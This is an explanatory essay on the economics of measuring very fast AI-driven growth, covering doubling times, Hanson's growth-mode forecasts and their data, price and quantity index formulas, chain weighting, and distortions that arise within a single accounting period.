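# Measuring AI-Driven Economic Growth That Doubles Faster Than GDP and Is Not Growth in One Good

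## What it means for an economy to double

Economic growth is an increase in the quantity of goods and services that an economy produces. Economists usually measure it with gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country newly produces in a quarter or a year. Gross world product (GWP) is the sum of all countries' GDP. It grows slowly. GWP doubled between 2000 and 2019, as Roodman notes in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), and humanity's earliest doublings perhaps took millennia.

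Some forecasters expect AI to make the economy double much faster. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, expects a fully automated economy to double its output roughly every year. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has published doubling times as short as a week.

If the economy started to double every few months, the number of people, the number of haircuts and the area of land in central London probably wouldn't double with it. The tonnage of steel might, and computation would almost certainly grow by much more than a factor of two. Binder counts physical output and doesn't convert it into GDP, arguing that such explosive growth would upend the prices the conversion needs. Anyone who wants a single number for the whole economy has to decide what to include and how to add it up.

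### The arithmetic, and what it assumes

A doubling time is the time a quantity takes to double. For steady growth it is

T = ln 2 / g

where g is the continuous growth rate and ln 2 is about 0.693. For a rate r quoted per year, g = ln(1 + r).

| Growth | Doubling time | Factor in one year |
|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 35 years | 1.02 |
| 3.7% a year (the world, 2000–2019) | 19 years | 1.037 |
| 30% a year | 2.6 years | 1.3 |
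| 100% a year | 1 year | 2 |
| Doubling every month | 1 month | 4,096 |
| Doubling every two weeks | 2 weeks | about 67 million |

The 30% row matters because some AI forecasts use that rate as their threshold for a growth explosion. The last two rows show that when doubling times are short, a small difference between them has a large effect. Starting from the same size, an economy that doubles every two weeks would be 16,000 times as large after one year as one that doubles every month.

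The formula works for any series of positive numbers, but "twice as much" means something only for a quantity with a true zero and meaningful ratios. Temperature in Celsius has neither. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees doubles the Celsius reading but not the heat, and the same rise in Fahrenheit is only from 50 to 68. Tonnes of steel qualify because zero tonnes is no steel, and 200 tonnes is twice 100 tonnes even when both are converted to pounds.

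A bundle of different goods has no such ratio until the goods are weighted against each other. Suppose an economy makes 100 tonnes of steel and gives 1,000 haircuts one year, then makes 400 tonnes and still gives 1,000 haircuts the next. If a tonne is worth ten haircuts, total output has grown from 2,000 haircuts' worth to 5,000, a factor of 2.5. If steel has meanwhile become so common that a tonne is worth only two and a half haircuts, the total has grown from 1,250 to 2,000, a factor of 1.6. The quantities are the same in both calculations, but the economy has more than doubled only under the first weighting.

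The European accounting text *General Principles of Measuring Price and Volume Indices* states that quantities can be added in an economic sense only if they are identical and have the same unit price. To add anything else, a statistician must first choose a rule. Diewert (2026), in *On the Theory and Practice of Proper Indexes*, discusses basket, stochastic, axiomatic and economic approaches to choosing one. The total then has a zero and its ratios are meaningful, but only under that rule.

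An economy's total output can keep doubling even if no part of it does. *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (Horii, 2025) sets out to explain steady growth of real GDP without exponential growth in the quantity, quality or variety of goods. In this theory, a constant number of new goods arrives in each unit of time, and GDP growth results from how prices and quantities change after each good is introduced.

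### How GDP adds things up

National accountants use money to add up different kinds of transactions. The European Commission's *Price and volume measures* (2010) describes the monetary unit as the only common denominator for such diverse transactions, but notes that it is neither a stable nor an international standard. Most of the vocabulary of GDP exists to deal with one of these two problems.

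**Value added** is an industry's output minus its intermediate inputs, which the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) defines as the goods and services the industry uses up in production. A bakery that uses $40 of flour to make bread it sells for $100 has added $60 of value.

**GDP** is, in simple terms, total value added, according to the United Nations' *Introduction* to the System of National Accounts, the international standard for these statistics. If a farm sells wheat to a mill for $15, the mill sells flour to a bakery for $40, and the bakery sells bread for $100, their sales total $155, but they add only 15 + 25 + 60 = $100 to GDP. If GDP counted total sales instead, it could grow just because the same flour was resold more times.

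**Nominal** values use the prices at the time, and **real** values remove the effect of price changes. If the bakery sells 100 loaves at $1 and a year later sells 100 loaves at $2, its nominal sales have doubled but its real output has not changed. Statisticians also call a real series a volume measure.

A **deflator** is the price index you divide a nominal value by to get a real one. The bakery's index rose from 1 to 2, so its $200 of sales becomes $100 at the old prices.

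When a product improves but its price stays the same, **quality adjustment** counts the improvement as a fall in price. Suppose a $1,000 laptop does twice the computing work of last year's $1,000 laptop. A statistician who measures laptops by the computing work they do will record that the price has halved. Real laptop output then doubles with no change in dollar sales or the number of machines.

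Statisticians can look up prices and sales, but they have to judge whether a product, such as this year's laptop, is "the same good" as last year's. Real growth rates depend on that judgement, and it matters more when technology changes quickly.

### Hanson's growth modes

The idea of a much faster growth phase owes much to Hanson's work on long-run economic history. Historians had long described human history as a sequence of hunting, farming and industry, and economists routinely treat growth within one era as exponential. Hanson knew of nobody who had formally combined these ideas before *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998), which did so using 54 estimates of world output from two million B.C. to A.D. 2000.

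In the fitted curve each "mode" of growth has its own constant doubling time. The fast modes start out tiny and keep up their pace until they make up most of the total. In the revision of May 2000 Hanson joined the modes with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) formula, which for two modes x and y is

C = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

With a = 1 this is ordinary addition. A large a makes the switch from the slow mode to the fast one sudden, and an a near zero makes it gradual. The estimated a is 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry, so farming replaced hunting abruptly, while industry replaced farming gradually. The average error was 1.7%.

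| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million B.C. | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million B.C. | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 B.C. | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | A.D. 2020 | about 145 times |

The forecast comes from the last column. If there is another growth mode and it is faster than industry by one of those three factors, the doubling time would fall from 6.3 years to 2.1, 1.3 or 2.3 weeks.

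Hanson's interpretation of the modes helps distinguish growth in one thing from growth in an economy. Some process is always growing faster than the whole economy. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double, and computer hardware had doubled every year or two for decades when Hanson wrote. Such processes almost always slow down once the size of the total economy limits them. A new mode, in Hanson's sense, is the very rare process that does not slow down and raises the whole economy's growth rate to its own.

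Hanson (2004), in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, looked for something that could do that a fourth time. It had to affect a large share of spending, which rules out energy and land. Hanson chose machines that can do almost everything people do, since about 70% of world income pays for human labour. The supply of machines can grow as fast as demand for them, so slow human population growth would no longer hold back output. Assuming a change as gradual as the industrial one, Hanson sketched growth of 6% in 2040, 8% in 2042, 50% in 2044 and 500% in 2046. The doubling time would fall from twelve years to under five months within six years. Hal Finney, who forwarded the essay to a mailing list, asked how it squared with another of Hanson's essays, which argued that the world economy needs a lot of time to absorb even a technology as broadly useful as the computer. The essay's emphasis on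 labour partly answers this, but it better explains why the final growth rate could be high than why the change should take only a few years.

### A forecast from three cases

Hanson's estimates of the next doubling time have varied. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, June 1998) gave a range of one month to four years. The May 2000 revision gave one to two weeks, and the abstract of another version of the paper gives a time "measured in days, not years". The 2004 essay gave seven to sixteen days, and Hanson's 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum, *Economics Of The Singularity*, gave a week to a month.

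Some of this movement comes from the choice of curve. Hanson also fitted a plain sum of four exponentials, which matched the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8%. That model puts the industrial doubling time at 15 years and needs an extra mode with a 58-year doubling time, for which Hanson had no natural interpretation. Its speed-ups are much less regular, and the same extrapolation gives a next doubling time of 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years. The estimate Hanson called "remarkably precise" is therefore precise only if one assumes the CES form, since two curves that fit the data almost equally well give answers from nine days to four years.

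Also, only two of the three speed-ups in the table are transitions between economies. The first speed-up is from animal brains to human hunters, and Hanson acknowledges that growth in brain size is not obviously growth in world product.

One of those two relies on a doubling time of 6.3 years, which nobody has observed. World output was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote, and 6.3 years is the doubling time that the curve approaches for industry. The fitted parameters imply that output would double in about 13 years from 2000, but Roodman's figures put it at 19. The world economy has been moving away from the pace the forecast starts from.

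The other relies on very little data. Only two of the 54 points lie before 10,000 B.C. One is a genetic estimate of about ten thousand people two million years ago, and the other is an estimate of about half a million people around 750,000 B.C. Roodman objects to both. The genetic figure measures the breeding population from which people today descend, which may be far smaller than the number of people then alive. The half million seems to be an arithmetic error, since the area and density in the original source multiply to 9.65 million. Hanson himself calls the data on the animal, forager and early farming eras "pretty poor" in *Testing My Growth Model*.

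One can also read the same history without any modes. Roodman fits a single equation in which the growth rate rises smoothly with the size of the economy:

growth rate = s × Yᴮ

where Y is GWP, s is a constant and B comes out at about 0.55, before allowances for decay and random shocks. Each doubling of output then raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46, so that each doubling takes about a third less time than the last. Projected forward, this reaches infinity, in a median year of 2047, which Roodman agrees collides with the laws of physics. The smooth curve has trouble with the past as well. In a discussion of the essay *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman reports that the model, fitted to data up to 1700, is surprised by how high output was in 1820 (a p-value of about 0.1), and allows that growth may be best seen as episodic after all. The essay's author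 finds it likeliest that growth within each early era was a hard-to-characterise mess under some rough ceiling.

The claim that growth rates have changed by enormous factors is still fairly well supported, because the broad contrast between farming and industry does not depend on any one curve. There is much weaker support for the claim that the next change would bring doubling in weeks.

### The quantity changed along the way

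Hanson acknowledges in his articles that he measures growth differently in different eras. In the IEEE Spectrum article, "the thing whose growth is at issue" is first the universe, then brains, then the hunting, farming and industrial economies. For hunters and farmers, the measure is in effect the number of people. The 1998 paper states world product in units of people living at subsistence.

Population is a reasonable proxy for output in a Malthusian economy, where population grows until income falls back to subsistence. Any new ability to produce then leads to more people and hardly raises income per person, so population grows roughly in line with output. In the last century or so, wealth has grown faster than population, and the proxy no longer works.

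Most of Hanson's series comes from *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998) by J. Bradford De Long, an economic historian at Berkeley. De Long multiplied existing estimates of world population by estimates of GDP per head. For 1820 onward, he took GDP per head from the economist Angus Maddison. From the early nineteenth century until about the Second World War, each extra percentage point of annual population growth went with $1,165 more GDP per head, and De Long applied this relation to earlier dates. "World GDP" before 1820 is therefore the number of people times an income inferred from how fast that number was growing. His population figures rise from 5 million in 5000 B.C. to 900 million in 1800, an average doubling time of 908 years, which is almost identical to the 909 years Hanson fitted for the farming economy.

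Roodman doubts that a relation from the period when the world was leaving the Malthusian trap also holds for the millennia before it began to leave. De Long's method can be checked against estimates that Maddison later published for some of those earlier dates. In Maddison's estimates, income per head fell from $467 in the year 1 to $453 in 1000, then rose to $566 by 1500. De Long's method gives a large rise in the first period, from $404 to $494, and a small one in the second.

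De Long also worried that, at the modern end of the series, Maddison's method values past goods at recent prices and makes no allowance for goods that people in the past could not buy at any price. He remarks that he would be extremely unhappy to receive his current income if he could buy only kinds of goods that existed before 1800, whereas by Maddison's reckoning he would have lost nothing. In some growth models, real output is proportional to purchasing power times the number of goods that can be produced. De Long judged that about three-quarters of world spending goes on commodities that did not exist in 1800, and inferred that the range of goods had grown fourfold. He therefore multiplied growth since 1800 by four, "somewhat arbitrarily". He published a "preferred" series with this allowance and an "ex-Nordhaus" series without it, named after the economist William Nordhaus, whose argument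 had prompted the allowance.

| World GDP, billions of 1990 international dollars | With new goods ("preferred") | Without ("ex-Nordhaus") |
|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 175 | 650 |
| 1900 | 1,103 | 2,052 |
| 2000 | 41,017 | 38,282 |
| Growth, 1800–2000 | 234-fold | 59-fold |
| Average doubling time, 1800–2000 | 25 years | 34 years |
| Average doubling time, 1950–2000 | 15 years | 18 years |

Both columns describe the same people, factories and harvests. The allowance adds two doublings, both after 1800, because the ratio between the two series is constant before then. This widens the gap between farming and industry. Hanson used the series that includes the allowance. Roodman leaves it out because product quality and diversity also grew between 800 and 1800, and nobody has a figure for how much.

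The choice of series also affects Hanson's test of the models. When fitted only to data up to 1900, the sum of exponentials predicted that world output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and the CES version, which Hanson prefers, predicted 22-fold. The sum came much closer to the actual figure of 37-fold, but that figure comes from De Long's preferred series, which includes an allowance for new goods. Without the allowance, output grew 19-fold, so the predictions would be compared with a figure about half as large, though refitting the models to that series would change their predictions too.

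## How the growth of many goods becomes one number

Real GDP growth is an average of the growth rates of all the goods an economy produces, weighted by how much people spend on each. If a good accounts for 20% of spending and its quantity rises by 1%, it adds 0.2 percentage points to real GDP growth.

### Why spending shares are the weights

Write p for a good's price and q for its quantity. Total spending V is the sum of price times quantity over all goods:

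V = Σ pq

Over a very short time, V changes by Σ p dq because quantities change and by Σ q dp because prices change. Dividing both by V gives

growth of V = Σ sg + Σ sπ

where, for each good, s = pq/V is its share of spending, g is the growth rate of its quantity and π is the growth rate of its price. The term Σ sg is real growth and Σ sπ is inflation. The economist Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, defines the growth of real consumption in the same way.

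Prices make sensible weights when people can buy as much as they like at the going price, because they then keep buying a good until another dollar spent on it benefits them no more than a dollar spent on anything else. Trammell shows that if everyone also has the same homothetic preferences, so that rich and poor divide their budgets among goods in the same proportions, Σ sg equals the growth of an index of people's utility. Without that condition, the equality no longer holds, and measured growth can depend on the path that prices and quantities take between two dates.

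When only one good grows, the economy's doubling time is, by the formula, the good's doubling time divided by its share of spending. If AI services double every month, the economy doubles every 100 months while they make up 1% of spending, every ten months at 10%, and every two months at 50%.

### Three ways to compare two dates

Statisticians compare prices and quantities in two periods rather than observing them at every instant. If prices have changed between the periods, they have to choose which prices to use. Let the subscript 0 mark the earlier period and 1 the later one.

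A **Laspeyres** quantity index values both periods' output at the starting prices:

L = Σ p₀q₁ / Σ p₀q₀ = Σ s₀(q₁/q₀)

A **Paasche** quantity index values both at the closing prices:

P = Σ p₁q₁ / Σ p₁q₀ = 1 / Σ s₁(q₀/q₁)

A **Fisher** index is the geometric mean of the two:

F = √(L × P)

L is usually larger than P because people buy more of the goods that have become relatively cheap, and the starting prices give those goods a high value. The order can reverse because, as the United Nations' *Measuring prices, volumes and productivity* explains, firms that set prices may shift their output towards goods that have become more expensive.

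### One year of AI services

Suppose people spend $100 in January, including $1 on AI services. Every month for a year, the quantity of AI services doubles and their price halves, while the quantities and prices of everything else stay the same. One unit of AI services is the amount $1 bought in the first January.

| | First January | Next January |
|---|---|---|
| AI services, units | 1 | 4,096 |
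| Price of a unit of AI services | $1 | $0.00024 |
| Other goods, units | 99 | 99 |
| Price of a unit of other goods | $1 | $1 |
| Total spending | $100 | $100 |

At the starting prices, output rises from $100 to $99 + $4,096 = $4,195, a factor of 42. At the closing prices, output rises by 1%, from $99 + $0.00024, or just over $99, in the first January to $100 in the next. The Fisher index is √(41.95 × 1.0101), or about 6.5.

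| Index | Growth in real output | Average doubling time | Matching change in prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laspeyres (starting prices) | 42-fold | 2.2 months | down 98% |
| Paasche (closing prices) | 1% | 69 years | down 1% |
| Fisher | 6.5-fold | 4.4 months | down 85% |

Nominal output hasn't changed, so any growth in quantities must come with an offsetting fall in prices. The last column gives the price index that offsets the quantity index exactly. The Laspeyres quantity index pairs with a Paasche price index, the Paasche quantity index with a Laspeyres price index, and the Fisher quantity index with a Fisher price index.

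The gap widens as AI services grow. The other 99 units soon hardly affect the Laspeyres index, which then doubles nearly every month, as AI services do. The Paasche index can never exceed 1/(1 − s₁), however much AI services grow. When the closing share is 1%, that limit is 1.0101. The Fisher index is the square root of the product of the other two, so it ends up doubling about every two months.

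### Why no set of prices is the true one

At the starting prices, all 4,096 units count as $1 each, but people wanted only one at that price. People willingly paid a dollar for the unit they bought in the first January, yet it counts as only a fortieth of a cent at the closing prices. According to the United Nations chapter, the earlier and later periods are equally justifiable as a basis for comparison, and neither formula is superior.

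The statistician Jack Triplett argues that real GDP is an analytic concept that nobody could observe directly even with perfect data, whereas spending can in principle be observed and added up. His note appears in *Preview of the Comprehensive Revision of the National Income and Product Accounts*, Landefeld and Parker's article explaining BEA's move away from fixed prices.

The disagreement is usually modest, as in Triplett's example. Between two years, people go from 30 oranges and 10 apples to 20 of each, as the price of oranges doubles from 10 to 20 and the price of apples rises from 20 to 25. Fruit output grows by 20% at the first year's prices and by 6% at the second year's. Triplett averages these to 13%, but choosing another figure in the range would not matter much. The choice of average matters a great deal when the range runs from 1% to 42-fold.

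The Fisher index, a compromise between the Laspeyres and Paasche indexes, has two properties that neither has on its own. Swapping the two periods gives the reciprocal of the index, so growth from one period to the other and back cancels out. Multiplying the Fisher quantity index by the Fisher price index also gives the ratio of spending in the two periods.

The Törnqvist index is also symmetric. It multiplies the goods' growth factors together, each raised to the power of its average share in the two periods. According to the United Nations chapter, the gap between it and the Fisher index should be very small, which is right for ordinary changes. But in the AI example, the Törnqvist index is 4,096^0.01, or 1.087, which means growth of about 9%, while the Fisher index shows more than sixfold growth from the same data.

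The Törnqvist figure is exactly right for people who always spend 1% of their budget on AI services. The Fisher figure is exactly right for people with different homothetic preferences, who would spend 1% in both Januaries but over 40% at some point in between. Both groups would produce the same data in the two Januaries, but monthly data could distinguish them. In this example the share stays at 1% throughout, which favours the Törnqvist figure, the lower of the two. Calculating growth over shorter intervals and chaining the results uses this information.

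### When the AI share of spending changes

In the example, spending on AI services stays at $1 because each halving of the price doubles the quantity people buy. AI's share of spending rises if people respond more strongly than that to lower prices, and falls if they respond less strongly. The table keeps the same 4,096-fold rise in quantity and varies how far the price of AI services has to fall for people to buy that much. Other goods still don't change.

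| AI share at the end | Fall in AI price | Total spending at the end | Growth at starting prices | Growth at closing prices | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 41,000-fold | $99 | 42-fold | 0.1% | 6.5-fold |
| 1% | 4,096-fold | $100 | 42-fold | 1% | 6.5-fold |
| 50% | 41-fold | $198 | 42-fold | 2-fold | 9.2-fold |
| 90% | 4.6-fold | $990 | 42-fold | 10-fold | 20-fold |

The Laspeyres index is the same in every case because it doesn't use closing prices. It therefore doesn't show whether the economy has reorganised itself around AI or AI services have become too cheap to matter. The Paasche index does, because it uses closing prices. If AI services have a 90% share, the economy is ten times as large even at those prices.

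The share matters just as much for later growth. If AI services keep doubling every month, an economy that spends half its money on them doubles every two months, while one where they have fallen to 0.1% of spending takes 83 years. A forecast that AI output will double monthly therefore implies very little about GDP without a forecast of what people will spend their money on.

### Computers and the switch of 1996

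US statisticians faced a milder version of this problem with computers. From around the Second World War, BEA calculated real GDP at the prices of a single base year, which it moved forward from time to time. This works well for years near the base year, but the errors grow for years further away, because the goods whose output rises fastest tend to be those whose relative prices fall.

Computer prices made the problem urgent. After the mid-1980s BEA adjusted them for quality with the hedonic method, which estimates what buyers pay for a product's characteristics. Whelan (2000), in *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*, worked out how fast the US economy would have grown in 1998 under different base years. (NIPA stands for the national income and product accounts, which contain US GDP.)

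| Prices used | US real GDP growth in 1998 |
|---|---|
| 1995 | 4.5% |
| 1990 | 6.5% |
| 1980 | 18.8% |
| 1970 | 37.4% |

At 1970 prices, the US economy would have been on course to double in a little over two years. These figures probably understate the effect, because Whelan used broader categories of goods than BEA does. At 1992 prices, Whelan estimated growth of 5.5%, while BEA's unpublished estimate was 6.6%. The chain-weighted figure was just under 4%.

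The distortion also appears in the statistics people were using at the time. When BEA moved the base year from 1982 to 1987, its estimate of average growth for 1982–88 fell by 0.3 percentage points a year. For years before the base year, growth is understated instead. *Using Chain-Weighted NIPA Data* (San Francisco Fed, 2002) cites BEA figures showing that manufacturing grew by 1.7% a year between 1977 and 1987 at 1987 prices, but by 2.7% with chain weights.

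*Chain-weighting*, which Steindel wrote in December 1995, shortly before the change, gives an example much like the one with AI services. An economy makes only potato chips and computers. Every five years the number of computers doubles and their price halves, so spending on them stays at $10,000, while output of potato chips grows slowly. Between 1977 and 1992 this economy grows by 253% at 1977 prices and by 53% at 1992 prices. Averaging the two growth rates for each five-year period and compounding the results gives growth of 108%.

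Steindel also explains why old prices can mislead even when nothing of substance changes. A factory might be able to switch easily from widgets to computers, using the same materials and labour. Computers cost more than widgets in 1987, but by 1995 the two sell for the same price. If the factory switches in 1995, real GDP in 1987 dollars rises, though the factory's output is worth no more than before.

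In 1996 BEA switched to a chained Fisher index, which calculates growth between each pair of neighbouring years using both years' prices, then multiplies the annual results into a series. According to BEA's *Estimating Methods*, this removes the bias that comes from fixed weights, and percentage changes no longer depend on the choice of reference year. BEA also no longer has to revise past growth rates every time it updates its weights. Whelan calculates that, under the old system, moving the base year from 1990 to 1995 would have cut published growth for recent years by over two percentage points.

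Some critics of the change believed that high technology was setting off a growth spurt, and objected that the new figures would hide it. Steindel replied that moving the base year to 1992 would also have lowered measured growth, and that it's hard to defend 1987 prices merely because they give a higher number. The critics also thought that BEA overstated inflation within individual industries, and so understated their growth. That may well have been right, but chain weights only combine the industries' growth rates, so they can't correct errors in them.

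### Why chained dollars do not add up

Real consumption, investment, government spending and net exports added up exactly to real GDP under the old method, because it used one set of prices for all of them, but they don't with chain weights.

The San Francisco Fed's letter describes an economy in which people always spend half their money on computers and half on oranges. Computer output grows by 10% a year and orange output doesn't grow. Chained GDP then grows by about 5% a year, the average of the two rates. To express this in dollars, statisticians pick a reference year, set each real series equal to its nominal value in that year, and extend it using its own growth rate.

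| Chained dollars | Reference year | 10 years later | 15 years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | 50 | 130 | 209 |
| Oranges | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Sum of the two | 100 | 180 | 259 |
| Chained GDP | 100 | 161 | 204 |

After 15 years, "real computer output" is larger than "real GDP", even though both are calculated correctly. The computer series values every computer at the high price of the reference year, while the GDP series gives each computer less weight as computers get cheaper. People still spend exactly half their money on computers. In the AI example, AI services would rise from $1 to $4,096 in chained dollars of the first January, while the whole economy, if chained monthly, would rise from $100 to only about $109.

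This makes subtraction treacherous. US real GDP grew by 3.8% a year over 1996–98. If one subtracts real computer output from real GDP, the remainder appears to grow by only 2.1% a year, so that computers seem to have added 1.7 points. Whelan shows that the rest of the economy in fact grew by 3.2%, and computers added 0.6 points. A good approximation uses average shares of nominal spending:

growth of the total = θ × growth of computers + (1 − θ) × growth of everything else

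where θ is the share of computers. Real computer output was growing by 60% a year, so a contribution of 0.6 points implies that θ was about 1%. That happens to be the share of AI services in the example.

Ratios of chained-dollar series are misleading in the same way. If one divides real US investment in information-processing equipment by real investment in all equipment, both in chained 1992 dollars, the result rises from 7% in 1970 to 50% in 1998. The share of actual spending rose from 22% to 34%. Whelan recommends using nominal shares to show where resources go, because they always add up to 100%, and contributions to growth to show what is driving the total. BEA publishes those contributions.

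Chained series can distort even the estimated rate at which capital wears out. Economists often infer this rate from real investment and the change in the real capital stock. With chained series, this method makes average US depreciation appear to double, from 4.0% in 1960 to 8.3% in 1997. Whelan instead averaged the depreciation rates of different types of capital, weighted by their nominal shares, and found a rise from 5.8% to 7.0%. The same problem arises when dividing real AI investment by real GDP or comparing it with a real stock of machines.

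### Does real GDP miss technological revolutions?

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that real GDP mostly tracks the goods that technology has changed least. His desk holds a laptop, a smartphone with maps of most of the world, and noise-cancelling earbuds that play almost any music. In 1960, the equivalent of any one of these would have cost at least a hundred times an average person's annual income, if anyone could have made it at all. US real GDP has grown only about sixfold since then, though these goods might lead one to expect growth by a factor of hundreds.

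Wentworth explains the gap with an economy that makes three units each of apples and brass, at $1 a unit. A new technique cuts the price of brass to ten cents, and output of brass rises to 15 units. The price and output of apples stay the same. At the old prices, total output rises from $6 to $18, a factor of 3. At the new prices, it rises from $3.30 to $4.50, a factor of 1.36. Wentworth argues that official statistics tend to use recent prices, so they give little weight to goods that have become cheap. Transistors have become perhaps a trillion times cheaper since 1960, and at today's prices all the transistors of 1960 are worth practically nothing.

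Wentworth argues that if statisticians recalculate growth at the prices after a jump in technology, the jump will look small in hindsight, because the goods that are still expensive will dominate the total. Wentworth uses this to challenge the view, held by some people, that smooth GDP growth in the past is evidence that AI progress will be smooth too.

The argument is correct for an index that uses recent prices throughout, and the same effect puts a ceiling on the Paasche index. If a good accounts for 1% of spending at the end of the period, no increase in its quantity, however large, can add more than about 1% to real output.

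Wentworth knew that BEA had used chain weights since 1996, but thought the lesson was much the same over long periods. His argument is weaker here, because a chained index weights each good by its share of spending at the time, and a lower price doesn't reduce that share if people buy correspondingly more. If a good holds a steady 1% of spending while its quantity rises a trillionfold, it raises chained output by about a third, provided the links are short. With a steady 10% share, it would raise chained output nearly 16-fold, while output measured at closing prices would rise by 11%.

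In the case of computers, the goods that changed most produced most of the measured growth in equipment investment. Prices of information-processing equipment fell very fast, but its share of equipment spending rose. Whelan calculates that it accounted for 63% of the growth in chained real equipment investment between 1980 and 1998.

A narrower version of Wentworth's claim holds for chained indexes. If a good's price falls faster than its quantity rises, its share of spending shrinks, and further progress in making it adds less and less to measured growth. In the apples-and-brass example, brass falls from a half of spending to a third. A good that never takes more than a small share can't move the total much either, unless its growth is enormous. Smooth GDP growth is therefore still poor evidence that the underlying technologies advanced smoothly. With chain weights, though, this is because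 of how people divide their spending, not because earlier growth is recalculated at later prices.

It is also unclear what the missing factor of hundreds was supposed to measure. A price is what people will pay for the last unit they buy. A rich person in 1960 might have given a hundred houses for one smartphone, but the whole country couldn't have paid that for every smartphone Americans own today. At old prices, every phone is counted as if it were worth as much as the first, and at new prices, as if it were worth only as much as the hundred-millionth. The phones' total value to their users is the sum of what people would pay for each successive phone. GDP doesn't measure this total willingness to pay, because it counts only price times quantity.

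In the AI example, if people always spend $1 of their $100 total on AI services, the qth unit is worth about 1/q dollars to them. Going from 1 unit to 4,096 is then worth ln 4,096, or $8.32. At the starting prices, the same increase is worth $4,095, and at the closing prices it is worth $1. Real growth as a share-weighted average gives nearly the same answer as willingness to pay, since twelve months at 0.693% comes to 8.3%. A finely chained index is therefore a fair guide to what people would pay for the year's *additional* AI services. It does not measure what they would pay to keep AI services altogether, because that also depends on the value of the first unit, which they already had at the start of the year.

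Wentworth agrees that 1960 prices don't measure value, but still regards GDP at old prices as the best guide to how strange the future would look to people today. Wentworth is not convinced that total willingness to pay is the right quantity to extrapolate when forecasting AI. Trammell also criticizes real GDP, but rejects going back to base-year weights. If someone turned the oceans into orange juice, Trammell argues, output at the old price of orange juice would explode. The world would be strange, and people on the beach would have free orange juice, but the economy would not have grown in any sense that matters.

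## When output doubles within a single accounting period

National accountants add up a quarter's or a year's transactions as if prices had stayed the same throughout. *Aggregating Sub-Annual Current Price Value of Changes in Inventories to Annual Totals* (Lal, 2001) calls this assumption of "price homogeneity" a basic axiom of the accounts. It never holds exactly, but it causes little error when inflation is low and the economy grows by 3% a year. If the output of AI services doubles every month, their price and quantity in January are no guide to those in December.

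### Annual, quarterly and monthly links

In the earlier example, people spend $1 of every $100 on AI services, whose quantity doubles and whose price halves every month. A Fisher index that compares one January directly with the next shows growth of 551%. Calculating the index every month and chaining the results gives 9.4% for the same year.

In the first month, AI services go from one unit at $1 to two units at 50 cents. At the old price, total output rises from $100 to $101, or 1%. At the new price, it rises from $99.50 to $100, or 0.5%. The Fisher index gives about 0.75%. Total spending on AI services is still $1, so the next doubling adds about 0.75% again, and twelve such months compound to 9.4%.

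The annual calculation has no such intermediate steps, and half of it values all the extra units at the first January's price.

| Weights updated | Growth of AI services in each link | Laspeyres | Paasche | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 4,096-fold | 4,095% | 1.0% | 551% |
| Every six months | 64-fold | 166% | 2.0% | 65% |
| Every quarter | 8-fold | 31% | 3.6% | 16.5% |
| Every month | 2-fold | 12.7% | 6.2% | 9.4% |
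| Every week | 1.17-fold | 9.4% | 8.0% | 8.7% |
| Continuously | – | 8.7% | 8.7% | 8.7% |

For a good with a small, steady share s of spending that grows k-fold within each link, a Fisher link adds about

s × (k − 1/k) / 2

to growth, while the continuous calculation adds s × ln k. The two nearly agree when k is close to 1. If a link spans one doubling, the Fisher figure is about 8% too high. If it spans two, the figure is 35% too high, and if it spans three, nearly 90%. How often statisticians need new weights therefore depends on the fastest-growing good rather than on the whole economy. This economy takes more than eight years to double, but it needs monthly links.

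*Elaborating the accounts*, a chapter of the United Nations' 2025 System of National Accounts (SNA), recommends that countries using Fisher indexes calculate quarterly growth with quarterly weights and then adjust the quarterly series to match the annual one. This normally improves the quarterly figures, because annual data are usually more accurate. In the AI example, the adjustment would make them worse by replacing growth of 16.5% with growth of 551%.

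### The year's total and December's output

Suppose the whole economy doubles every month, so that output is 1 in January, 2 in February and 2,048 in December. The year's total is 4,095. December accounts for half of it, and the first six months together account for 1.5%. Twelve months at December's pace would produce 24,576, six times the year's total.

| Growth | December's share of the year's output | December's output × 12, relative to the year's total |
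|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 8.4% | 1.01 |
| Doubling every year | 11.2% | 1.35 |
| Doubling every quarter | 22% | 2.6 |
| Doubling every month | 50% | 6 |

At 3% growth, the year's total GDP and the annualized pace at the end of the year are nearly the same. At the growth rate in the last row of the table, they differ by a factor of six, so a forecast of "this year's GDP" is ambiguous by that much unless the forecaster specifies which one is meant.

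Annual totals can also put growth in the wrong year. Suppose monthly output stays at 1 through June, doubles every month from July to December, and then stays at 64. The total for that year is 132, against 12 the year before. The next year's total is 768, an almost sixfold increase, even though monthly output didn't change during that year.

Quarterly figures reduce this delay. But US statisticians quote quarterly growth at an annual rate, which raises the quarter's growth factor to the fourth power and magnifies any error in it. If they overestimated one quarter's output by 10%, the annualised growth factor would be 46% too high.

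Price changes within the year can also distort measured output. In its manual on quarterly accounts, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) warns about the common practice of deflating a year's spending by a simple average of monthly price indexes. In the 1% example, people spend $12 on AI services over the year, and the twelve monthly prices average about 17 cents. Dividing the spending by the average price gives 72 units, but people bought 4,095.

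The growth rate is still correct if every year has the same pattern. If AI services instead stopped growing after the second January, this method would show them growing about 680-fold from the first year to the second, when the true figure is 12-fold. To avoid this error, the IMF starts from the total quantity of each uniform product over the whole period.

### When frequent linking goes wrong

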